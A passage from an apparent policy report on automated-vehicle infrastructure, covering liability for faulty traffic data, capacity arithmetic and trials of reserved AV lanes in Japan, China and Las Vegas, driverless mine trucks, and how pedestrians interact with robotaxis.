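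European law has moved some way in that direction. Walker and Lockhart explain that the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software and related services, and gives navigation systems that supply traffic data as an example. They also conclude that national road authorities are responsible for data that their subcontractors deliver. European law requires countries to publish information on data quality and to communicate inaccuracies, but it sets no direct technical requirement for how accurate the data must be. An injured person might therefore have to argue about what accuracy was reasonable. Spain's data decree leaves such disputes to existing law.

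If a contractor failed to report a closure but had set out cones that any attentive driver would have seen, the AV operator would have a weak defence, because its car should have recognised them. The contractor would be more exposed if it had reported the wrong lane and the car had merged towards the workers as a result. Even then, a court might ask why the car didn't slow down and check. Signed messages would help to establish what happened, since they record which key sent what and when. The operator would probably hold the record of how the car used the message. CMS, a law firm, suggests reversing the burden of proof because victims may struggle to prove their case when manufacturers control the data.

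Who pays for errors would also affect how the system develops. If road authorities had to pay for every error, many would publish less, or attach so many disclaimers that the data became useless for driving. If contractors never had to pay, they would have less reason to remember the switch. In a workable division, contracts might penalize contractors for closures they fail to report. The AV operator would remain liable to anyone its car injures, but could recover money from a careless sender. The operator would then have a financial reason to keep the car's own miss rate low, however good the messages became.

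## Lanes and roads reserved for automated vehicles

Only automated vehicles may use a reserved lane, either always or at set hours. Unlike messages about road works, a reserved lane changes which road users an AV encounters. This should make prediction easier, and the road might also carry more traffic, because AVs that react quickly can follow each other closely. A rule that helps with one of these benefits can work against the other, although supporters often present them together.

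### What separation removes

Separation comes in degrees, from a painted lane to a site that the public never enters.

| Form of separation | What it mostly removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved lane marked by paint and signs | Human drivers directly ahead and behind | Drivers cutting in, debris, breakdowns, weather, merging |
| Fenced road, or a lane behind barriers | Also cut-ins, oncoming traffic, most pedestrians and cyclists | Debris, breakdowns, people who climb in, weather, entrances and exits |
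| Guideway or tunnel | Also crossings with other traffic; in a tunnel, rain, snow and low sun | Objects on the track, breakdowns with no way round, intruders, stations |
| Closed industrial site | The public and untrained drivers | Staffed vehicles, workers, rain, dust, roads that move as work advances |

Close following makes some of the remaining hazards worse. At 100 km/h, a gap of 0.9 seconds puts the fronts of two cars 25 metres apart, which leaves about 20 metres of clear road between them. If a ladder is lying in the lane, the first car hides it from the second car's sensors until the first car swerves. The second car then has about 0.7 seconds before it reaches the place where the first one was. A radio warning would help only if the first car had recognised the ladder.

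Breakdowns also matter more in a busy lane. If AVs pass at intervals of 0.9 seconds, 67 of them arrive behind a stalled car every minute. They can steer around it in a painted lane if they can drive in mixed traffic, but behind a barrier or in a tunnel they have to wait unless there is a shoulder.

Entry and exit are hard at every level of separation. A reserved lane is often on the side of the carriageway farthest from the ramps, so an AV has to cross several lanes of human drivers to reach it. A 5-metre car that merged into a 20-metre gap would have about 7 metres in front and behind, a distance it would cover in a quarter of a second at 100 km/h. The AVs in the lane therefore have to widen the gap first, which reduces the lane's extra capacity each time.

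### Following distances and lane capacity

Road engineers often measure following distance as the time between the fronts of two successive vehicles passing a point. Suppose this time is 1.8 seconds when a human drives either vehicle, and 0.9 seconds when one AV follows another. A lane of human drivers then carries 3,600 ÷ 1.8 = 2,000 vehicles an hour, and a lane of AVs carries 4,000.

In mixed traffic, the shorter gap appears only when two AVs happen to be next to each other. If AVs make up a share *p* of the traffic and the order is random, the chance that a vehicle is an AV is *p*, and the chance that the one ahead is also an AV is *p* again. The chance of both is *p*². The mean gap is therefore:

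1.8 × (1 − *p*²) + 0.9 × *p*² = 1.8 − 0.9*p*² seconds

The first AVs add very little capacity, because the proportion of vehicles that are AVs following other AVs is the square of the AV share. When AVs are 20 per cent of the traffic, only 4 per cent of vehicles are AVs following AVs. Four mixed lanes then carry about 8,160 vehicles an hour, 2 per cent more than with no AVs.

Reserving one of four lanes for AVs puts every AV behind another AV, but it leaves human drivers with three lanes, which can carry 6,000 vehicles an hour. If 80 per cent of the traffic is human-driven, those three lanes fill up when total traffic reaches 7,500 vehicles an hour. The reserved lane then carries 1,500 AVs an hour and has room for 2,500 more, while human drivers queue beside it.

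When AVs make up 40 per cent of traffic, the reserved lane and the other three reach capacity at the same time, and the road carries 10,000 vehicles an hour, compared with about 8,700 if all four lanes are mixed. The two layouts have equal capacity at an AV share of about 28 per cent, the value of *p* at which 6,000 ÷ (1 − *p*) equals the capacity of four mixed lanes.

The table also covers higher shares, where one lane can't hold all the AVs. The last column assumes that AVs fill the reserved lane first and the rest mix with the human drivers.

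| AV share | Four mixed lanes | One reserved lane, AVs must use it | One reserved lane, AVs may also use the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 20% | 8,160 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| 40% | 8,700 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 60% | 9,760 | 6,670 | 10,390 |
| 80% | 11,760 | 5,000 | 11,940 |

If AVs have to stay in their own lane, reserving one works better than mixed traffic only while AVs make up between about 28 and 45 per cent of traffic. An authority could avoid this limit by letting AVs use any lane, or by reserving a second lane as their numbers grew. Even if AVs can use any lane, a reserved lane has almost no advantage when they make up 80 per cent of traffic, because most AVs in mixed traffic are already following other AVs.

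The calculation assumes full lanes, steady speeds, cars of one size, and no ramps or lane changes. The break-even point hardly depends on how closely AVs follow each other. Increasing their gap from 0.9 to 1.2 seconds moves it only from 28 to 27 per cent. The break-even point can't fall below 25 per cent, since human drivers lose a quarter of their lanes. If AVs kept the same 1.8-second gap as people, a reserved lane would reduce capacity unless exactly 25 per cent of cars were AVs, and even then it wouldn't increase capacity.

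The assumption that vehicles travel in random order is more doubtful, because AVs could find each other in mixed traffic and travel in groups. If AVs made up 20 per cent of traffic and half of them followed another AV, four mixed lanes would carry about 8,420 vehicles an hour, which raises the standard a reserved lane has to meet.

AVs are far below these shares today. In September 2026, Waymo had more than 4,000 driverless cars in 14 cities and Tesla had more than 200 (Condon, 2026, *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears*). Even if AVs reached 1 per cent of freeway traffic, a reserved lane would carry about 60 cars an hour next to three full lanes. For now, a case for reserving a busy lane has to rest on making driving easier for AVs.

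### Published simulations of reserved lanes

*Investigating the Effects of Reserved Lanes for Autonomous Vehicles on Congestion* (Talebpour, Mahmassani and Elfar, 2017) simulated lane changes and merging, which the calculation above leaves out, on a hypothetical two-lane road with an on-ramp and a four-lane stretch of highway in Chicago. Reserving a lane could increase the traffic carried once AVs made up more than 50 per cent of vehicles on the two-lane road and 30 per cent on the four-lane one. The calculation above gives similar thresholds of 59 and 28 per cent. This agreement suggests that the main effect is human drivers' loss of a lane, which is proportionally twice as large on a two-lane road as on a four-lane one.

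The study also compared three rules for the lane: AVs had to use it, could choose whether to use it, or could drive themselves only while in it. Letting AVs choose, and drive themselves anywhere, reduced congestion and made travel times more reliable.

This result complicates the case for using a reserved lane to make driving easier. The lane would help most with perception and prediction if cars could drive themselves only there. But the rule that Talebpour and colleagues found beneficial requires AVs that can already cope with human drivers in the other lanes.

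*Potentials and Implications of Dedicated Highway Lanes for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) gave a less favourable result. It simulated traffic across the whole of Singapore, using realistic travel demand. The average journey became shorter with more AVs, but not with a lane reserved for them. While AVs were few, the lane pushed other drivers off the highways and on to major and small roads. This shift matters for safety because the smaller roads have more pedestrians, and a study of a single stretch of highway would miss it.

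The National Academies, which advise the US government, simulated two technologies in *Dedicating Lanes for Priority or Exclusive Use by Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2018), a report for road agencies. With cooperative adaptive cruise control, a car receives the speed of the car ahead by radio and so can follow it closely. With speed harmonisation, traffic approaching a bottleneck gets a recommended speed that smooths out stopping and starting. The National Academies acknowledged that most of the simulated applications belonged to Levels 1 and 2 on engineers' usual scale of automation. A human driver supervises at those levels, so the results apply to driver assistance more than to AVs. The report left lanes for automated trucks to later research.

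Letting other vehicles use a reserved lane makes better use of the road while equipped cars are rare. U.S. DOT's *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) and Dynamic Speed Harmonization (DSH) applications* (2018) summarizes a simulation in which equipped cars shared a lane with vehicles carrying several people, and fuel consumption could fall by more than 16 per cent. However, sharing also puts human drivers back in front of the AVs, which removes most of the lane's benefit for predicting what other vehicles will do.

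A reserved lane might also serve as an initial incentive to buy equipped cars, according to the National Academies, much as carpool lanes reward people for sharing rides. But the incentive is most useful when few people have such cars, which is also when the lane does the most harm to everyone else. Building an extra lane would avoid that harm, but *Dedicated lanes for connected and automated vehicles*, another simulation study, notes that paving one is expensive.

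### Automated highways in the 1990s

The United States tried to build roads for automated cars before the cars could drive themselves on ordinary roads. In 1991 Congress asked the transport department for a prototype automated highway by 1997. In August 1997 a consortium that included General Motors, Caltrans and several universities demonstrated one on 7.6 miles of carpool lanes on Interstate 15 in San Diego. Barriers separated the lanes from the rest of the freeway, and the organisers closed the lanes to other traffic.

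In the best-known demonstration, eight Buicks drove in a line about 6.5 metres apart. They steered by magnets buried along the middle of the lane and exchanged speeds by radio so they could brake together. If groups like this travelled at 65 miles an hour with 60 metres between groups, a lane would carry about 5,700 cars an hour, nearly three times as many as with human drivers.

The department ended its support for the consortium soon afterwards and shifted to driver assistance. The magnets were useful only to cars that could sense them, and a buyer had little reason to pay for such a car until many roads had magnets. At the same event, vehicles from Carnegie Mellon used cameras instead of magnets to follow the lane. Most later developers took that approach, as Templeton's rule would recommend.

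### Japan's night lane for trucks

Japan has gone further than most countries in setting aside part of a working motorway for automated vehicles. In April 2023, it planned to reserve a 100-kilometre lane, only at night, on the Shin-Tomei Expressway between Numazu and Hamamatsu, on the route from Tokyo to Nagoya. This stretch has three lanes in each direction and long straight sections (Sendai, 2023, *Japan Plans To Set Up New Highway Lanes For Autonomous Trucks*).

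Running the lane at night largely avoids the capacity problem. Suppose 1,500 vehicles an hour use one carriageway at two in the morning. Three lanes can carry about 6,000 and two about 4,000, so human drivers would hardly notice the loss. Long-distance lorries travel at night anyway. But road crews also tend to close lanes at night, and an automated lorry would then have to merge into mixed traffic or stop.

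Awan (2025) reported in *Tier IV successfully tests autonomous trucks on highway priority lanes* that Tier IV, a Japanese developer of driving software, had completed test runs of automated trucks in a highway "priority lane" by May 2025. Priority is weaker than a ban on other traffic, so an automated truck in the lane should meet fewer human drivers but may still meet some.

Drivers stayed in the cab during the trials of early 2026. From 16 to 20 February, Tier IV, the delivery company Yamato and the lorry maker Mitsubishi Fuso ran a semi-trailer with customers' goods on two round trips between Tokyo and Osaka, a route of about 500 kilometres. For 100 kilometres of each leg, on the Shin-Tomei, the truck operated at what Prime Mover Magazine calls Level 2+, an advanced form of driver assistance. The driver took their hands off the wheel but, according to EVMagz, still monitored the system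 and intervened when necessary. A human drove the other four-fifths of the route.

The team recorded how long the driver could go without touching the wheel, how accurately the truck kept to its lane, and how the trailer swayed and turned. These measures make sense for an articulated truck, but they concern steering, which a reserved lane does not make much easier. A test of the lane itself would compare the driver's interventions there with those on a similar stretch of ordinary motorway.

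A second group, led by the trading company Toyota Tsusho, ran a single semi-trailer on the Shin-Tomei and the older Tomei Expressway from 13 February to 12 March. The group used Level 2 automation, according to EVMagz, and also studied whether such a service would be profitable. Jen (2024) had reported a more ambitious government plan to allow Level 4 trucks, which need no driver within their operating domain, on the Shin-Tomei from 2026, without depending on V2X.

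Even so, Japan has added roadside equipment, because reserving a lane does not help a truck merge into it. Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, has included merging information for automated trucks in its measures for parts of the Shin-Tomei expressway. A supplier's account, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Autonomous trucking shifts into gear in Japan*, describes one system for trucks joining the expressway and another that reports obstacles beyond the range of their own sensors. A loaded truck benefits from both more than a car would, because it accelerates slowly and takes longer to stop.

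The ministry also has a plan for a fully separate route, "Autoflow Road", for unmanned freight vehicles between Tokyo and Osaka. They would carry small, frequent shipments on standard pallets, and MLIT expects them to cover 8 to 22 per cent of a future shortage in freight capacity. That wide range suggests that the design is still open. Jiji Press reported that the vehicles would run day and night at about 70 to 80 km/h, and that the ministry planned a test by fiscal 2027 on an unopened section of the Shin-Tomei. Because there would be no other traffic, the vehicles would need little of the software that a robotaxi needs on city streets.

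### Michigan and China

In 2020, Michigan announced a corridor for connected and automated vehicles between Detroit and Ann Arbor, mostly along Interstate 94. The state's partner, the company Cavnue, began with a pilot of about three miles, where sensors on roadside poles monitor traffic and can report hazards to equipped vehicles. Ordinary cars can still use the pilot lane, so the pilot tests whether roadside sensors detect things that a car would miss, but not the effects of separating automated vehicles from other traffic.

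The designers of China's expressway from Beijing to Xiong'an, a new city south of the capital, set aside the innermost lane in each direction for automated driving. The road has four lanes each way, as in the calculation above. If the lane were closed to human drivers at all hours, it would increase capacity only once AVs made up more than a quarter of the traffic. An authority can provide for such a lane cheaply while planning a road, then leave it open to everyone until there are enough AVs to fill it.

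### Pods on their own tracks

Small driverless vehicles have carried passengers on their own tracks for half a century. West Virginia University's system in Morgantown opened in 1975 and links five stations with rubber-tyred cars on a concrete guideway. At Heathrow airport, about 20 battery-powered pods began running between a car park and Terminal 5 in 2011. A central computer schedules the vehicles, and the guideway keeps out cars, bicycles and pedestrians.

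The track replaces most of the driving task. A pod has to follow a known path, keep its distance from other pods under the same control, and stop at the right place, which engineers could manage with the computers of the 1970s. It does not have to identify what is beside it or estimate what a stranger intends. But it can go only where somebody has built a guideway, which is the limit Templeton warned about.

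A guideway doesn't keep out every obstacle, either. In 2020 a boulder came down a hillside onto the Morgantown track, and a car hit it, injuring passengers. A vehicle on a guideway needs either sensors that detect obstacles ahead or a fence that can stop a boulder.

### The Las Vegas tunnels

The Vegas Loop should be a good test of how much separation helps, because it uses ordinary Teslas on a road closed to everyone else. The Boring Company, Elon Musk's tunnelling firm, has run it under and around the Las Vegas Convention Center since 2021. By September 2026 it had carried more than four million passengers and was still the company's only working system (Lambert, 2026, *Elon Musk's Boring Company raises $3B at $23B valuation, led by UAE*).

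*Tesla self-driving cars are being tested in Boring Co. tunnels* (Mathews, 2025) describes two one-way tunnels side by side, each with a single lane, so there is no oncoming traffic or overtaking. Steve Hill, who runs the local visitors' authority, told Mathews that the tunnels should be much easier for the cars than Austin's open roads because the company controls what and who comes in. However, trespassers have entered the tunnels.

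Tests without passengers began at the end of 2024, using the same Full Self-Driving software that Tesla sells to car owners. By August 2025 there had been no accidents, but the safety drivers had "periodically" taken control. The tunnels removed most of the difficulty of predicting what other road users would do, but they made perception slightly harder. Hill thought the rock walls and bright coloured lights made odd lighting for a car that relies on cameras alone. He described full autonomy as "a ways off".

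A visitor from heise, a German technology site, noticed something similar before the self-driving trials. The car's display often showed nonexistent oncoming vehicles in the tunnel, including lorries. Tesla claims to have fixed the fault. A human driver could ignore the display, but software that detected a nonexistent lorry would have to brake for it, and the car behind would have no room to pass.

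From the autumn of 2025, passengers could take self-driving rides on one route, between the convention centre's Central Hall and the Encore hotel, with a safety driver in each car. In the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Boring Co. Vegas Loop*, Hill called the system "one of the easiest environments you're going to find" for developing a safe autonomous network, but gave no date for removing the driver. The cars still had human drivers in late June 2026, according to BASENOR's *Boring Company's Vegas Loop Runs on AI and Just Two Operators* (2026). BASENOR is a weak source because it sells Tesla accessories, but it would have little reason to understate Tesla's progress.

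Meanwhile, driverless cars spread on ordinary streets. Broderick (2026) reported in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* that Hyundai's subsidiary Motional was carrying Uber customers in fully driverless cars in Las Vegas by 2 December 2026. Tesla's robotaxis without safety drivers, about 200 by Condon's figures, were operating on public roads in Texas and Florida. Driverless cars were therefore operating in city traffic before there was firm evidence that cars in the tunnels ran without drivers.

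This doesn't prove that the tunnels are harder to drive in. The visitors' authority has to approve each step and has said it wants passengers to feel confident first. Safety drivers may also be useful in an emergency. If a car stalls or catches fire in a single-lane tunnel, someone has to get the passengers out and deal with the cars behind. On a street, a robotaxi with a problem can usually pull over and let its passengers walk away.

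The Loop is also becoming less separate from ordinary roads as it grows. Its cars already drive to the airport, partly on ordinary streets, and the company planned to let them go 60 miles an hour in a new tunnel, up from 35 in the existing ones, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Boring Co.'s Vegas Loop's future build detailed by company president*. A car that could drive itself only in the tunnels would need a driver waiting at the exit. If it could also handle the streets, the tunnels would do little for it beyond letting it avoid traffic.

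### Driverless trucks in mines

Mining companies run some of the world's largest vehicles without drivers. Rio Tinto began using driverless haul trucks in Western Australia's Pilbara region in 2008, and other companies followed there and elsewhere. The trucks carry ore on private roads that they share with graders, water trucks, diggers and supervisors' pickups, all with people in them.

The mine handles this by making every vehicle report its position. A staffed vehicle in the driverless area must carry a satellite receiver and a radio that transmits its position, speed and direction. The control system draws a safety zone around each vehicle and permits each haul truck to drive only the next stretch of its route. If another vehicle's zone overlaps that stretch, the truck slows down or stops. Each zone has to allow for the vehicle's movement between reports and for errors in its reported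 position.

Signs and gates mark the edge of the area where the automated haul trucks operate, and a vehicle without a transmitter may enter only with an escort. Drivers learn how the trucks behave before they go in, and can stop them with an emergency button. A truck also stops if it loses its radio connection. The trucks use lidar or radar to detect obstacles, but they have to infer far less from sensor data than a robotaxi does, because the other vehicles transmit their positions by radio.

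Rio Tinto has said for years that its driverless trucks have caused no injuries. This is plausible, since many mine accidents involve tired drivers, and driverless trucks have no driver who could be injured. But the claim comes from the operator, and a fair comparison would need hourly collision rates for driverless and staffed trucks on similar roads.

In August 2014 a driverless truck at a Pilbara iron-ore mine turned across the path of a staffed water truck and the two collided, leaving the water truck's driver with minor injuries. The driverless truck had detected the water truck and braked, but too late to stop. The state's mines regulator found that the water truck's driver had not been fully aware of the path the driverless truck would take. Both vehicles were in the system and their positions were known, but accurate positions alone did not prevent the collision.

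Other failures came from the weather and the network. In 2019, two driverless trucks collided at a Pilbara mine after heavy rain, and press reports blamed a failed wireless connection for a low-speed collision at another mine, although the company denied that its automated system was at fault. A fully loaded haul truck can slide on wet clay even if its software has correctly located everything around it.

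### What a public road could copy

A freeway already meets some of a mine's conditions. It has no cross traffic, the law bans pedestrians and cyclists, and control room staff often monitor it by camera. Barrier-separated express lanes come closer to those conditions because they have few entrances. Many of their operators already identify cars by electronic toll tag, so these operators could limit a lane to registered AVs at night with little new construction.

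Fitting every vehicle with a transmitter would be much harder. A mine can check a few hundred vehicles at its gates, while four lanes of freeway carry 8,000 in an hour. If one in a thousand had a missing or broken transmitter, eight would pass every hour, and an AV that relied on the transmitters would not detect any of them. A more practical step is to equip the vehicles that cause the most unusual situations, such as maintenance trucks, ambulances and police cars, though AVs would still need to recognise everyone else without transmitters. With this equipment, the officer who swerved in front of a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in November might have been able to send it an instruction to slow down.

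Road authorities also lack a mine manager's power to train people and stop work. A mine manager can halt every truck after a storm and send an untrained driver home. A road authority that closed a freeway lane whenever its radio network failed would soon face complaints from people who had paid to use the lane. It would also have to deal with drivers who entered the lane by mistake or to get past a queue.

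Long-distance freight fits these limits best, because a truck can make the same trip between two depots every night. If the depots are next to the entrances, human drivers can take the trailers through town and hand them over to automated trucks for the motorway. Each automated truck then needs to handle only one road, and the authority has only a few entrances to control. Robotaxis benefit much less from a reserved lane, since nearly every passenger wants to be picked up and dropped off on a street open to everybody.

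## Keeping pedestrians off the roadway

A city could confine pedestrians to the pavement and let them cross only at fixed places. An AV would then less often have to predict whether a person is about to enter the road. Unlike a mine, a city can't close its streets to the public.

### Why people on foot are hard to predict

A car doing 50 km/h can't stop or move sideways within a second, so software can predict its position one second ahead to within a metre or two. In that second, a person at the kerb may stay there or take a long stride into the lane. People also turn back halfway across, or stop to pick up something they dropped.

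Pedestrians' choice of when to cross depends on many things a camera can't record. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of how pedestrians respond to convoys of automated lorries, lists factors from earlier research, including age, luggage, group size, weather, the purpose of the trip and the time already spent waiting. People who have waited a long time may accept a gap they refused earlier. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) reproduces this impatience. It also reproduces a more dangerous habit, in which people are more willing to step out in front of the faster of two cars that are the same number of seconds away. The faster car is farther off, which may be why it seems safer.

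Cities have four main ways to reduce this uncertainty.

| Measure | What the AV no longer has to predict | What it still has to handle |
|---|---|---|
| Fence along the kerb | People stepping out along the fenced stretch | Gaps at junctions and driveways, climbers, people getting out of cars |
| Footbridge or underpass | Crossings by the people who use it | People who cross at street level anyway |
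| Crossings only at signals | Much of where and when people cross | People crossing on red, slow walkers, turning traffic |
| Stricter enforcement | Some deliberate crossing elsewhere | Children, drunk people, anyone who misjudges a gap |

In the left-turn example, a red pedestrian signal would make the person at the kerb less likely to step out. The car could turn more readily, but its planner would still have to allow for someone ignoring the signal.

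Two recent incidents in California fall in the last column. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica. According to a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue and ran across the road between that car and the one in front. A fence along the kerb would not have stopped her, because she was already on the road side of it. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit her, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. She had minor injuries.

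In August a two-year-old fell while crossing a San Francisco street with her father, and a Waymo stopped within 13 feet of her. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the father thought the car had nearly run her over, while Waymo said it would not have hit her. The father and daughter were on a crosswalk, so stricter rules against crossing elsewhere would have made no difference.

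### Ng and Brooks in 2018

Two years after his essay on changing roads, Andrew Ng proposed also changing how people behave near them. A reporter from The Verge had asked him whether an AV could cope with a pedestrian on a pogo stick. Ng thought that many AVs could at a crossing, but that bouncing along the middle of a highway would be really dangerous. He would rather work with the government to "ask people to be lawful and considerate" than build AI for the pogo stick. Ng had a financial interest in the question because his venture fund had invested in Drive.ai, a self-driving start-up.

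Brooks replied in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, where he pretended not to believe that Ng had said this and attributed the words to a "Professor Confused". Developers had promised cars that would fit into existing streets and eliminate traffic deaths. Brooks argued that under Ng's proposal they would do this only once everybody had learned to behave differently around them. People who had never bought or ridden in an AV would have to learn this too, and would take the blame if a car hit them. Brooks added that if governments could change behaviour by asking, they should ask people to stop driving drunk, which would save lives at once without any new cars.

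Ng gave a fuller defence to the Los Angeles Times later in 2018. He repeated his essay's comparison with railways and said people had also learned that children may run out from a stopped school bus. The school bus example fits his argument poorly, because it is the drivers who slow down for the children. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, told the newspaper that Ng was redefining the goal to make the job easier. Marcus said that if safe self-driving required complete separation from pedestrians and human drivers, trains already provided it.

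Brooks also cited driverless trains as evidence, noting that they usually run behind glass walls and platform doors. A reader objected that London's Docklands Light Railway runs self-driving trains from open platforms. Brooks replied that each of those trains has a staff member on board to control the doors.

Ng was right that better software can't remove every risk, since a car needs some distance to stop however well it predicts what people will do. But a public request would mostly influence attentive adults, whose behaviour is already the easiest to predict. It would have little effect on a toddler who falls over or a drunk person walking home.

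A car designed to rely on pedestrians crossing lawfully may fail when one doesn't, just as a car that relies on closure messages may fail when a message is missing. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors had detected her, but federal investigators found that Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

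### Brooks's streets, and what robotaxis did on them

In his 2017 IEEE Spectrum article *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People*, Brooks had already described what he thought the cars would have to learn, using examples from his neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts. People there cross the narrow residential streets wherever they like, but look for a sign from the driver before they commit themselves. In a longer version on his blog, Brooks noted that they often step into the road expecting the second approaching car, not the first, to let them cross. When snow covers the pavement, they walk in the road and expect cars to pass them carefully.

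At the busier Central Square, so many people use the crossings that a driver on a side street may wait a long time to get out. Pedestrians who notice a patient driver sometimes hold back and wave the car through. In parts of New York, people avoid eye contact with drivers to force them to yield. Brooks also imagined an AV at a stop sign with two people on the corner, who might be about to cross, chatting, or waiting for a school bus. He asked how long the car should wait, and predicted that bored people would tease it by pretending to step out.

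He expected AVs to be "very wimpy drivers" that slowed everyone down. He thought ride-hailing would begin in districts where people reliably obeyed walk signals, and suggested parts of San Francisco might qualify.

Waymo's cars were timid, but the company made them less so by changing the software. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that they had been the most polite cars on San Francisco's roads. Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, told her that the company had since tried to make them "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive become disruptive, and because it needed the change to expand in such a busy city. A man crossing in front of a Waymo noticed the difference when it began accelerating as soon as he had cleared its front end.

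This assertiveness is a problem for pedestrians. In December 2024 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, repeatedly stepped onto a marked crosswalk near his home to see if Waymos would stop. He recorded more than a dozen that did not, according to *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024). In a response quoted in Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo said its cars look for "signals of pedestrian intent" such as forward motion, and also consider the speed and closeness of other vehicles. Fowler had taken one step and then stood still, so the software may have classed him as waiting. Looking for signs of intent is a workable way to handle Brooks's two people on the corner, but Fowler pointed out that California law requires cars to stop for a person in a crosswalk whether or not the person is moving.

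The injury record suggests that the cars handle pedestrians well overall. Waymo's own comparison, reported in September 2026, found that its cars had 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had over 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body, did not publish a separate figure for pedestrians. But its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes of all kinds over an earlier 50 million miles, almost the same as Waymo's overall figure of 82 per cent.

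These results weaken the case for clearing people off city streets so that AVs can drive there safely, but they don't settle whether pedestrians will slow AVs down once most traffic is automated.

### Crossing as a game of chicken

Adam Millard-Ball, a transport planner and economist then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, argued in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) that they would. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Millard-Ball applied the game to a driver and a person at a crosswalk. Each would rather go first, but would rather give way than collide.

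The person's side of the decision comes down to an inequality. If *p* is the chance of being hit, *H* the harm that would result and *V* the value of the time saved, the person steps out when:

*p* × *H* < *V*

Suppose stepping out now saves a pedestrian 20 seconds, which they value at 10 cents, and they count being hit as a loss of $1 million. Stepping out is then worthwhile to them if the chance of being hit is below 1 in 10 million.

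| Approaching traffic | Chance of being hit | Expected cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver, who may be distracted or drunk | 1 in 10,000 | $100 | Wait |
| AV that always yields | 1 in 20 million | 5 cents | Cross |
| The same AV, with a 1% chance of a $200 fine for crossing | 1 in 20 million | $2.05 | Wait |
| 999 such AVs for every human driver, and the person can't tell them apart | 1 in 6.7 million | 15 cents | Wait |

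Nobody makes this calculation at the kerb, but people learn from experience which cars stop. UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* describes how the pedestrian in Millard-Ball's model gave way to a conventional car but crossed in front of a self-driving one, which yielded. Millard-Ball added the condition that the car must have room to brake. He wrote that, for a passenger, the trip would resemble "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children" (quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*).

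The last row of the table shows how much depends on whether people can recognise a car as an AV. Ng and Lin wanted AVs to look distinctive so that people would make allowances for them, but people could also use the distinctive paint to tell which cars they could safely step in front of. Brooks reported that one manufacturer made its test cars look like ordinary models for fear that human drivers would bully them.

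Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes Millard-Ball's three possible outcomes for cities. Under "pedestrian supremacy", people cross city-centre streets at will, and cars drop passengers at the edge of the centre. Under a "regulatory response", cities put up fences and fine people for crossing, and pedestrians are legally responsible for most collisions. In the "human driver" outcome, people keep driving because an AV that yields to everybody is too slow. In HERE's *Can pedestrians rule the roads?*, Millard-Ball said the model was "certainly not a prediction", since several outcomes were possible.

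### People who step in front of automated cars

Some pedestrians did start testing the cars. The Los Angeles Times reported that by 2018 Waymo was regularly meeting people who stepped in front of its vehicles, moved away and stepped back again. Human drivers may also take advantage of automated cars. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found in an online driving experiment that people took the right of way from an automated car, but did so again much less often if the car's software adapted to penalise them.

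People may also quickly learn how boldly they can cross in front of AVs. *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* (2023) had people cross a virtual four-lane road in front of AVs. Their past habits as pedestrians, including how often they broke the rules, did not significantly predict how they crossed. The researchers concluded that experience with the AVs mattered more.

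The most direct test of the game, *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026), used a real vehicle. In it, 27 people each crossed 20 times in front of a small automated car with a safety operator on board. Software chose the car's speed every half-second. It was designed to make the car more likely to yield as the two got closer, but always to leave some chance that the car would go first. The pedestrian won 57 per cent of the contested encounters and the car 43 per cent, so a car that sometimes does not yield can make progress. The study did not compare this car with one that always yielded.

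The researchers used seconds of lost time to measure how much people wanted to avoid a collision. The value that best fitted people's choices was 3 seconds, whereas the researchers would have expected millions for a real crash. The car's top speed was 0.2 metres a second, so slow that participants had to take tiny steps to match it. Participants caused three emergency stops by deliberately testing the operator. With so little at stake, the experiment can't establish how people would treat a car doing 30 miles an hour. But it does suggest that coming uncomfortably close, without threatening injury, may be enough for a car to get its turn.

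Waymo's assertive software is based on a similar idea, and it undermines the assumption in Millard-Ball's model that AVs always yield. The company's growth in San Francisco suggests that pedestrians have not brought its cars to a halt, but it is weak evidence about the city he imagines, where most cars are automated and everyone knows it. Waymo's cars are still a small part of the traffic, so someone who steps out in front of one may encounter a human-driven car in the next lane.

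### How jaywalking became an offence

The regulatory response has a precedent. Before cars became common, people in American cities walked, traded and played in the street, and courts generally expected drivers to look out for them. As traffic deaths rose in the early 1920s, many people blamed the cars. In 1923, about 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for devices that would stop cars in the city from exceeding 25 miles an hour.

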